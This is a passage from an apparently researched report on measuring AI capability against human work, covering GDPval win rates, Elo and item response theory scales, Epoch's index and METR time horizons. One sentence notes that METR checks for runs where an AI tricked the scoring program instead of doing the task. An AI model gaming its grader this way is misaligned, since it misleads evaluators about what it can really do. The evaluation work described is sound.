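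For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation read the request and reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task for each model. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

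In the first results, from 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work graders rated as better than or as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% and the older GPT-4o had 12.5%. By April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%. In about seven months, the best AI went from losing about half of its comparisons with professionals to losing 15%.

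Counting ties with wins makes the AI look somewhat better than it is. Suppose two equally good professionals compete and graders call 20% of the comparisons a tie. Each wins 40%, so each "wins or ties" 60%. Parity is therefore 50% plus half the share of ties. Claude Opus 4.1, at 47.6%, was more than 2.4 percentage points below parity. GPT-5.5 is above parity unless graders called about 70% or more of its comparisons a tie.

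Graders also disagree, with two professionals giving the same verdict only 71% of the time. Random disagreement moves results towards an even split, so the gap between a model and professionals appears smaller than it is, whichever is better. The result also depends on elicitation. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work thoroughly, for example by viewing its own slides as images, its win rate rose by five percentage points.

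A win rate does not show how bad the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues had further experts rate a sample of the cases that GPT-5 had lost. The most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and in 23% of ratings the new expert preferred the AI's version. In about 29% of ratings, the expert judged the work bad or catastrophic. The catastrophic cases, roughly 3% of the losses, included wrong diagnoses and advice that would cause physical harm. A win rate counts each of these the same as a loss over poor formatting, although a hospital would care more about them than about the other 97%. Nobody rated the professionals' losing work in the same way, so the comparison doesn't show whether people make such mistakes less often.

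More recent results say less about people. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gave ratings from GDPval-AA v2, an adaptation by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, instead of win rates against professionals. These are Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins and losses among many competitors into one number for each. The expected share of wins for A against B is

1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400)).

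GPT-5.6 Sol had 1,748 points and GPT-5.5 had 1,494, so Sol should win about 81% of comparisons between the two.

systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* puts professionals' own work at about 1,000 points on this scale. If that is right, GPT-5.5 should beat a professional about 95% of the time, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 962 points, should win only 45%. Those figures fit poorly with the 84.9% and 67.3% that OpenAI had published in April, which included ties. The two versions run the models with different software and may use different kinds of judges, and either could explain the mismatch. Elo also assumes that one number per competitor predicts the outcome of every pairing, which can fail if professionals and AI win for different reasons.

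A later version, GDPval-AA v2.1, replaces the human reference point with an AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose score is fixed at 1,600 points (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). Patwardhan and colleagues had pointed out that stronger models could replace the human baseline over time to keep the test from becoming too easy. Such a scale can still rank new models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on version 2, which means that Astra should win about 44% of comparisons with Sol. But an evaluator can't tell from a rating tied only to another AI whether AI does the work better than an accountant or a nurse.

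### One scale for different tests

People and AI have often taken different tests, and 85% on an easy test may show less ability than 40% on a hard one. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the high jump. Knowing that an athlete cleared 85% of her attempts is of little use unless we also know how high the bar was. A coach who knows that she can clear two metres can predict that she will fail at three.

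Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of tasks and the ability of those attempting them together. Educational testers developed it to compare students who had taken different exams. In its simplest form, often called the Rasch model, each test-taker has one ability, θ, each question has one difficulty, b, and the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

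If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. A test-taker whose ability is one unit above the question's difficulty has a 73% chance, and two units above gives 88%. Ability minus difficulty, θ − b, is the log odds of success. "One-parameter" refers to the single number, difficulty, that describes each question. Other versions add a second number, the slope, for how sharply a question separates strong test-takers from weak ones.

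The analyst can't observe ability or difficulty directly, so a computer estimates both from a table of who got which questions right. It searches for the values that make those results most likely. Only the differences between these values matter, so the analyst can set the zero point anywhere.

This allows comparisons between test-takers who never answered the same question, as long as other test-takers' results link the two tests. Suppose people score 50% on test A and an AI scores 50% on test B, and all the questions within each test are equally hard. An older AI system took both tests, scoring 73% on A and 27% on B. Its ability is therefore one unit above the difficulty of A and one unit below that of B, so B is two units harder than A. The people's ability equals the difficulty of A and the AI's ability equals the difficulty of B, so the AI is two units ahead. The model predicts that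 the AI would score 88% on A and the people 12% on B.

Both predictions rely on the assumption that the same things make a task hard for everyone. Suppose people get 90% on finding objects in cluttered photographs and 10% on multiplying ten-digit numbers in their heads, while an AI without a calculator gets 10% on the photographs and 90% on the multiplication. Multiplication is 4.4 units harder than the photographs according to the people's results but 4.4 units easier according to the AI's, so no single difficulty for each task fits both. The best compromise is to treat the tasks as equally hard and the test-takers as equally able, which gives a prediction of 50% in all four cases and an error of 40 percentage points in each.

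The link between tests A and B has the same weakness, because it comes from an older AI's scores. If test B is hard for AI because of its diagrams, which people read easily, the people might score far above 12% on it. An evaluator can check for this by having a few people take both tests and seeing whether the gap between their scores matches the gap for AI.

Romero and colleagues defend a common difficulty scale, citing evidence that the errors of people and AI are correlated on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams when difficulty is measured well. This evidence supports a common scale within one kind of task more strongly than a single scale for all tasks, and they themselves use separate scales for different abilities.

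Prunty and colleagues also give each AI a profile, with a level for each of 18 abilities such as working memory. A profile can show that an AI is stronger than people in one ability and weaker in another, but it requires far more data than a single number does.

### Levels tied to the world's population

An ability of 1.7 on a Rasch scale means nothing by itself. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe a general way to interpret such numbers. The analyst estimates how difficult each task is for AI, relates difficulty to a quantity people understand, and finds the value of that quantity at which an AI has a 50% chance of success. Time horizons use the time people need for a task, while Romero and colleagues use the share of the world's population that could do it.

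Their level for a question is L = −log_B(p), where p is the estimated share of people who would answer it correctly and B is the base of the scale. The conversion has three steps:

- A language model reads each test question and uses written rubrics to rate how much it demands of each of 18 abilities and areas of knowledge, from 0 to 5.
- Language models estimate p from existing test results.
- For each ability, the researchers take the questions for which it is the highest demand, average their estimated difficulty at each rubric level, and fit a straight line through the averages. The slope m of the line gives the base, B = 10^m.

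The original rubrics assumed a base of about 10 for every ability, meaning that each step up would leave a tenth as many people able to succeed. The fitted bases were very different:

| Highest demand of the question | Fitted base | Fall in the share of people who succeed, from level 1 to level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (the time needed to read and do the task) | 32 | about 33,000-fold |
| Attention | 17 | about 5,000-fold |
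| Knowledge | 5.1 | about 130-fold |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | about 4-fold |

By these estimates, an AI that reaches level 3 in attention has matched a rarer human ability than one that reaches level 4 in knowledge. A chart of uncorrected rubric levels would show the opposite.

Some of the fits are poor. The line for "atypicality" (how unusual a task is) explains only 12% of the variation in the averages. For social reasoning, the line slopes the wrong way, so tasks rated harder come out easier. Romero and colleagues attribute the reversed slope to a shortage of hard examples. On the school test TIMSS, the estimates correlated with the true results at about 0.59 for a group of countries that included the United States and England, but at about 0.02 for a group that included Singapore, Egypt and Indonesia.

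The levels that matter most for severe risks are also the most uncertain. Romero and colleagues report average errors in percentage points. An error of three points barely changes the level of a question that half the world can answer. But if one person in 10,000 has a skill, an estimate of 3% instead of 0.01% would change the level from 4 to 1.5 and the estimated number of people with the skill from 800,000 to 240 million. The estimates for rare skills may well be closer than that, but it's impossible to tell from an average error in percentage points.

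"The world's population" includes babies and people with dementia, as Romero and colleagues acknowledge, so an AI could reach the average more easily than it could match healthy, educated adults. They compare their choice of reference population to defining the metre, where using the reference consistently matters more than which reference is chosen.

### An index without people

The research group Epoch AI also uses item response theory, but its Epoch Capabilities Index is not measured in a unit based on human performance. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks by linking them through models tested on several of them. The index can therefore compare models released years apart, even when the older benchmarks have become too easy to separate new models.

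Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. Two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4, show what the slope does. If a model's index value rises from 140 to 150, its expected score on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, goes from 39% to 59%. On ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope, it goes from 25% to 72%. The same ten points therefore mean different things on different tests.

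Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150. One point is a twentieth of the gap between them, and no value corresponds to a novice, a professional or an expert. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a trade-off, in which Epoch AI gives up a unit that people understand so that it can combine many kinds of benchmark. The arithmetic of adding people as extra test-takers would be easy, but the benchmarks' difficulty scores come only from AI results, and people may find different benchmarks hard.

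The index is more useful for measuring the pace of AI progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method, proposes using it to detect sudden accelerations, such as those that might occur if AI began automating AI research. The index could be falsely reassuring about misuse, because highly specialised models may get low values despite being very capable in their own field, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes. A protein-design model, for example, could be dangerous at an index value that would look harmless in a general chatbot.

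### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two AI systems with the same average score can differ greatly in consistency. Suppose both succeed on 90% of attempts. The first always fails on the same tenth of the tasks, while the second has a 90% chance on every task. Over ten attempts at each task, the first gets 90% of the tasks right every time. The second does so on only about 35% (0.9 to the power of 10), although it solves almost every task at least once.

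For an attacker who can retry, the relevant number is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k if the attempts are independent and each has chance p of succeeding. For a bank that lets AI process payments, the relevant number is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is p^k under the same assumptions.

Repeated runs of an AI on the same task often can't be treated as independent. Nguyen and Fithian examined repeated runs by 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. If the runs had been independent and each AI's chance of success had depended only on how long the task takes people, about 60% of the sets of runs would have been all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. Running an AI fifty times on each of twenty tasks therefore gives much less information than running it once on each of a thousand tasks.

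SRE-Bench, a test directly relevant to hacking, shows the same pattern. It measures whether models can work out the logic of a program without its source code. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. Sol would have solved 96% within four attempts if all the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, but it failed nearly a third of the tasks every time. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four, leaving less than 1% unsolved. OpenAI does not give the share that Astra solved on all four attempts, which could be anywhere from about 60% to 75%, depending on how its failures were spread across tasks.

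Prunty and colleagues argue that a lower-scoring AI system that fails on identifiable kinds of task is more usable than a higher-scoring one that fails unpredictably, because people can be assigned the tasks the first system gets wrong. When failures are unpredictable, someone has to check all of the system's work.

Human baselines rarely include a figure for consistency. A person who has solved a task remembers the solution, so a second attempt mostly tests memory. An evaluator can instead restart an AI with no trace of the first attempt. Giving people several versions of each task would avoid this problem, but it would cost several times as much.

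## What does it show to measure AI by how long a task takes a person?

METR measures AI capability in hours of human work, which are easier to picture than points on a capability index. It rates each task by its human time, meaning how long a skilled person takes to complete it. An AI's time horizon is the human time at which its chance of success falls to a chosen level, usually 50% or 80%. An AI with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

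The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not how long the AI works on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an AI might spend twenty minutes on a two-hour task. Combining many small jobs does not lengthen the horizon. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task in METR's sense is more like fixing a complex program in which each repair exposes a new fault.

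### From timed attempts to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from a list of four files, takes a developer three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Working out from examples how to convert data between two formats, then writing a program to do it, takes 56 minutes. Getting a tool that tests trading strategies to run thirty times faster takes eight hours.

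METR paid professionals to attempt the tasks and asked them to work as fast as they could. The professionals had about five years' relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. They made just over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. For 21 tasks without human attempts, METR estimated the time itself.

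The human time of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If two people finish in one hour and a third takes eight, the geometric mean is two hours (the cube root of 1 × 1 × 8), whereas the ordinary average is three hours and twenty minutes. The geometric mean reduces the influence of a single slow person, and it suits a scale on which going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty.

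Each AI then tried each task about eight times in the original study, and six times in METR's later work. Every run counts as a success or a failure. Where a task gives a graded score, the pass mark is based on human performance. On seven machine-learning research problems, for example, it is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours. METR also searches the runs for cases where the AI tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work, and human reviewers decide whether to rescore them.

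The last step is to fit a curve to each AI's results:

logit(p) = a − b log₂(t).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, and logit(p) is the log odds of success. a reflects the AI's ability, and b is how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The values of a and b are the ones that best fit the AI's successes and failures. At a 50% chance of success the log odds are zero, so log₂(t) = a/b and the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes.

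Suppose b is 0.6 and the 50% horizon is 120 minutes. Then a is 0.6 × log₂(120), or about 4.14. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Solving 1.39 = 4.14 − 0.6 log₂(t) gives log₂(t) ≈ 4.6, so the 80% horizon is about 24 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. Each doubling of the time a task takes a person multiplies the AI's odds of success by about 0.55, so the AI would succeed on 35% of attempts at four-hour tasks and 23% at eight-hour tasks.

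The curve averages over tasks that can differ greatly in difficulty for the AI. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes at the time. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Anyone planning to use GPT-5 for a particular two-hour job would learn more from trying it on that job than from its horizon.

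### Is half the time good enough?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI progress, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that a chart built on it does not address reliability. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are a fourth to a sixth as long as 50% horizons, and the difference can be larger for a single model. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, its 50% horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, a record at the time. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* describes as about the same as that of older models.

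Whether a 50% success rate is low depends on how serious a failure would be. It may be enough for an attacker who can retry, but a hospital would need a rate much closer to 100%, which METR cannot measure. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate because they would outweigh the AI's real errors. The formula gives a 99% horizon of 36 seconds in the worked example, but this assumes that the curve keeps its shape at such high success rates.

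Marcus's criticism affects how long the horizons are more than how fast they grow. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon had doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207 days.

### The trend from 2019 to November 2026

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and o3, which it released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same height, so a straight line means exponential growth. The doubling time is 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than either linear growth or growth that keeps speeding up towards infinity.

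In January 2026, METR released a revised version called Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks with a human time of eight hours or more went from 14 to 31. The new tasks changed the results for models that had not themselves changed. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a GPT-4 version from November 2023 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. With older models lower and newer models higher, the trend became steeper:

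| Models released | Task set | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Since 2024 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The starting year and the choice of tasks both greatly affect the estimated doubling time, so an evaluator who quotes a doubling time without its period and task set leaves out most of what determines it. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so that the two versions measure slightly different trends.

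On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds tasks estimated to take people much longer, as well as more open-ended tasks that call for judgement. On the open-ended tasks, AI did worse than people, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, citing the news site The Information. It also reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

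A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, or a tenfold increase in a year. That is faster than the January figure for models since 2023 but slower than the one for models since 2024, so it does not by itself show whether progress has sped up or slowed down during 2026. It is clearly faster than the original paper's doubling time of seven months. Newsroom America reported that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, which fits the January revision better than the first results.

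The difference matters for forecasts. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and projected that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the best models can now complete 40-hour tasks half of the times they try, 167 hours is about two doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach it around mid-2027, a year before the earliest date in that range.

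### Why the longest horizons are the least certain

To find the task length at which an AI's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The task suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five.

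An interval this wide is compatible with very different rates of progress. At the bottom of the interval, Opus 4.6's horizon was barely longer than Opus 4.5's, which was 5 hours and 20 minutes on the same version of the suite. At the top, it was twelve times as long after two and a half months. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," and concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artefact.

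When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. Marcus replied that there was plenty of room left to measure at higher success rates. He has a point, because an AI that solves most of the longest tasks half the time may still fall short of 80% on much shorter ones, and METR has many of those. But an 80% horizon cannot show how long a project an AI might sometimes manage.

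When intervals are wide, a model may be stronger than its measured horizon suggests, as well as weaker. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, forecast a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. By March she thought 24 hours was much too low. She pointed out that agents had already written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into a form that a computer can run), which would take one person weeks or months. The agents' work was imperfect but better than their measured horizons suggested. The horizon reported in November, a working week, is close to the 40 hours that she had first thought unlikely.

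Another problem is that hardly anyone has done the longest tasks. METR had human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, and used estimates for the rest. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November suite are estimates too.

An error of the same proportion in every human time would not affect the doubling time. If all the human times were double their true values, every horizon would be doubled too, and the line on the chart would move up without changing its slope. But if the times were right for short tasks and double their true values for tasks above eight hours, horizons would gain an extra doubling as AI moved from the measured tasks to the estimated ones. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would look almost four months ahead of where it was.

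Kwa and colleagues may have found an example of this. When they repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, they got a doubling time of around 70 days, about half the 143 days they found for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The benchmark's human times are estimates of how long a fix would take someone who knows the software well. Kwa and colleagues suggest that these estimates may be too short, particularly for the easier tasks. That would exaggerate the difference in length between easy and hard tasks, making AI progress look faster than it is.

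### Which people, and which attempts?

In the original study, 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and METR left the other 272 out of its human times. Suppose one professional completes a task in two hours and another gives up after five. METR would record the task as taking two hours, although a typical professional evidently needs longer. An AI that completes the task in half of its attempts would be credited with a two-hour task, which understates its ability.

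How long a task takes also depends heavily on who does it. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with maintainers on a small set of real jobs from METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems because they first had to learn how the software worked. The AI's success rate matched the rate predicted from its horizon when the researchers used the contractors' times, but was lower than predicted when they used the maintainers' times. A two-hour horizon might therefore correspond to 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's work.

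METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and says that its human times probably overstate how long an expert would need in an ordinary job. Failed attempts make the human times too short and unfamiliarity makes them too long, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. For risk assessment, contractors are often the better comparison. A hacker who breaks into a company's network has to learn its systems, as a contractor does. But a developer's own research staff have known the code for years, so if the concern is that AI could replace them, METR's horizons make the AI look closer to doing so than it is.

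### What an equal jump on the chart is worth

In METR's formula, each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1. They replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a flexible curve, which could rise steeply, gently or not at all, and fitted its shape to the data.

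The curve was nearly straight over most of the range, as METR had assumed. Between 2 and 30 minutes, however, it was almost flat, so the suite's 30-minute tasks were on average hardly more difficult for AI than its two-minute tasks. Within that range, how long a task took people did little to predict whether an AI would succeed.

On METR's chart, a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, because both are tenfold. But the first takes a much smaller improvement than the second. Tasks from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard, so an AI that manages half of the three-minute tasks is already close to managing half of the 30-minute ones. If the straight line held, both rises would require the same improvement. With b = 0.6, that would be about 2 units of log odds, enough to raise an AI's success rate on a given task from 50% to 88%.

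This mostly changes estimates of past AI progress. The models in the flat stretch date largely from the time of GPT-4, and some of Nguyen and Fithian's estimates for them fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new methods give nearly the same estimates. The flexible curve predicted results better, by all twelve of the researchers' measures, on tasks they had held back from the fitting. For most individual models, though, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

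The longest tasks in the suite take about 30 hours, and nobody knows how difficulty for AI changes with task length beyond that. If month-long tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than week-long ones, a modest improvement could raise the horizon from a week to a month. If they are far more difficult, the horizon could level off while AI kept improving at the same rate. An evaluator who sees a sudden jump or plateau in the horizon should therefore check whether success rates on tasks of fixed lengths changed in the same way. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting these rates alongside the horizons.

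Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's improved horizons did. So METR's chart seems to record ability on its tasks well, even where the labels in minutes are inaccurate.

The match also helps explain why the trend is exponential. In METR's formula with a fixed b, the horizon is 2^(a/b), so if ability a rises by the same amount each year, the horizon in minutes grows exponentially. That growth is real, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute it, but it does not mean that AI's ability is itself growing exponentially.

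Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, objects more generally that benchmark results can show that one model is better than another but not how many times better, so they cannot settle whether progress is speeding up. This seems right about ability, since the data could not establish that a model with a ten-hour horizon is ten times as capable as one with a one-hour horizon. But labour can be measured in hours. Someone who wants AI to carry out a month-long project has to break it into pieces that the AI can handle and check each one, and the number of pieces falls as the horizon grows. A horizon measured in hours is therefore informative about risks that depend on how much human work a project still needs, even if ability has no scale.

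### Witkin's objections and METR's answers

In *Against the METR graph*, the writer Nathan Witkin argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers or threaten people's safety. His two main complaints are that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a very small, biased sample of its own peers.

A computer scores every METR task, which rules out most work that requires judging what is worth doing. None of the tasks involves cooperating or competing with others, few require the AI to economise on a limited resource, and very few penalise mistakes. METR acknowledges these limitations and describes its tasks as cleaner than real work. It also says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do eight hours of a professional's job.

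METR's defence is that the trend may hold even if the level does not. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the AI is working. AI did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but it improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This is only limited evidence against Witkin, because the messier half of a clean set of tasks is still fairly clean. Kwa and colleagues also say that progress could be meaningfully slower on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job. Success on a company's own work can be much lower than the horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March.

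The numbers in the second complaint are correct. A typical task had about four human attempts, and Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had to use an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks in the larger suite. The people who attempted the tasks were also unusually well educated. A more typical group of programmers would probably have been slower, which would lengthen both the human times and the horizons. Correcting this bias would make AI look more capable, so it doesn't support a sceptic's case.

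The small sample distorts the trend less than it distorts any single horizon, because every AI faces the same tasks and the same human times. If METR happened to choose tasks that are easy for AI, all the horizons would be too long. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope of the line than in the position of any point on it. They add that even if all their horizons were wrong by a factor of ten, the original trend would still imply that in under a decade AI will complete many software tasks that take people days or weeks.

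In the original suite, the logarithm of human time explained 83% of the variation in AI systems' average success, so the chart is some evidence of which well-specified software tasks AI can do and how fast that is changing. Witkin's "almost nothing" is therefore too strong. But many of the people who share the chart want to know when AI will be able to do whole jobs, and his criticism of the tasks is sound for that question.

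### Fields where human time says less

METR has also looked at horizons in fields outside software and found similar exponential trends but very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. An AI with a horizon of a week in programming could have a horizon of minutes in another occupation, so an evaluator who is worried about biological weapons can't use the software figure.

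In some fields, a time horizon may not mean much because the time a task takes a person is a poor predictor of whether AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian describe two such cases. In METR's study of other fields, Kwa and Cheng (2025) found only a weak relation between human time and AI success on questions about videos. A likely reason is that people need an hour to watch an hour of footage whether the question about it is easy or hard. Mertens and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on tasks from the wider labour market and also found that human time predicted success poorly.

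The formula shows what goes wrong in such cases. Suppose human time is so weakly related to success that b is 0.1 instead of 0.6, and the 50% horizon is again 120 minutes. The 80% horizon is then half a second. If the next model succeeds on 57% of two-hour tasks instead of 50%, its 50% horizon would rise to about 170 minutes with b = 0.6, but to about 14 hours with b = 0.1. A chart of horizons in such a field would make a small improvement look very large.

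The remedy is to check b, or the success rates themselves, before quoting a horizon. If an AI succeeds about as often on ten-hour tasks as on ten-minute ones, its overall success rate describes it better than a horizon does. There may also be a better measure of difficulty than time. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that robotics could need one, since people do many things in seconds that are very hard for machines.

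### Estimating human time from AI results

Timing professionals on long tasks is slow and expensive, and most benchmarks have no human times. BRIDGE, a method from 2026, uses AI systems' results on a task to estimate how long it would take people. It first applies item response theory to estimate the difficulty of many tasks from AI results alone. Some of those tasks have known human times, which the analyst uses to work out how difficulty relates to the logarithm of time. The analyst can then convert the difficulty of any other task into an estimated human time.

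Suppose tasks that take people 10 minutes have an average difficulty of 0, and tasks that take 80 minutes have an average difficulty of 1.5. Eighty minutes is three doublings of 10, so each doubling adds 0.5 to the difficulty. If AI results place a task that nobody has timed at a difficulty of 1, it is two doublings above 10 minutes, so its estimated human time is 40 minutes.

This makes it easy to put old benchmarks on METR's scale, but the accuracy of the estimates depends on how closely human time tracks difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch is a problem here, because if 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are equally hard for AI, difficulty cannot distinguish them. BRIDGE could also assign a human time of several hours to a puzzle that is hard only for AI and that a child might solve in a minute.

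Human times estimated from AI results will tend to predict AI results well, so it would be circular to use them as evidence that human time is a good measure of difficulty. That evidence can come only from timing people. An evaluator who uses BRIDGE for a task relevant to a serious risk should have at least a few people attempt it, particularly if the timed tasks included none of that kind.

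## Who does better when people and AI get the same time or money?

A time horizon measures the length of task an AI can complete, but it doesn't set how much time or money the AI can use. This matters little for a task with a clear end, such as repairing a bug. But making a program faster or a forecast more accurate has no clear end, so the result depends on how much time or money goes into it. On such tasks, AI can do better than people when both have a small budget and worse when both have a large one.

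### Two curves that cross

Suppose a firm wants to speed up a slow program. An engineer makes it 1% faster for every $1,000 of pay. An AI agent makes it 3.5% faster with the first $1,000, but then improves it only slightly more, leveling off at 4%. A test that stopped at $1,000 would show the AI doing three and a half times as well as the engineer. At $4,000 each, they would be tied at 4%, and at $10,000 each, the engineer would be ahead by 10% to 4%.

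Even though the agent does so well with $1,000, running it ten times may disappoint the firm. METR (2026) explains this by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can find only certain kinds of improvement is like a picker who can reach only the lower branches. It picks those apples quickly, leaving none for a second run. People pick more slowly but can also reach apples on higher branches.

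On RE-Bench (2024), which gives AI agents and human experts the same AI research problems, early agents outperformed the experts at low budgets and fell behind them at high ones. METR notes the same pattern on PaperBench (2025), which tests the replication of published AI research.

Newer agents keep improving their solutions for longer. In TasteVal, their test of AI research judgement, Jaffe and Sherburn gave each run 40 hours of computing. After the first 30 hours, 21% of GPT-5's runs improved on their chosen solution, compared with 43% for Claude Fable 5.1. Older models such as o1 mostly adjusted the settings of their first working solution.

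If AI's gains from extra time or money stop shrinking faster than people's, AI will be ahead at every budget. METR points out that if this happened throughout AI research, the field would count as automated under many definitions.

An evaluator should therefore test at the budget of whoever might do the harm. AI's early lead matters most at small budgets, such as a petty criminal's $500. A government weapons programme has far more to spend, so a short test could badly overstate how much of its staff's work AI could replace.

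### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR introduced a measure based on the crossing point, called an AI's expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which the AI achieves the same improvement as a person with the same money. The AI achieves more than the person below that budget and less above it. In the example of the slow program, the horizon is $4,000.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

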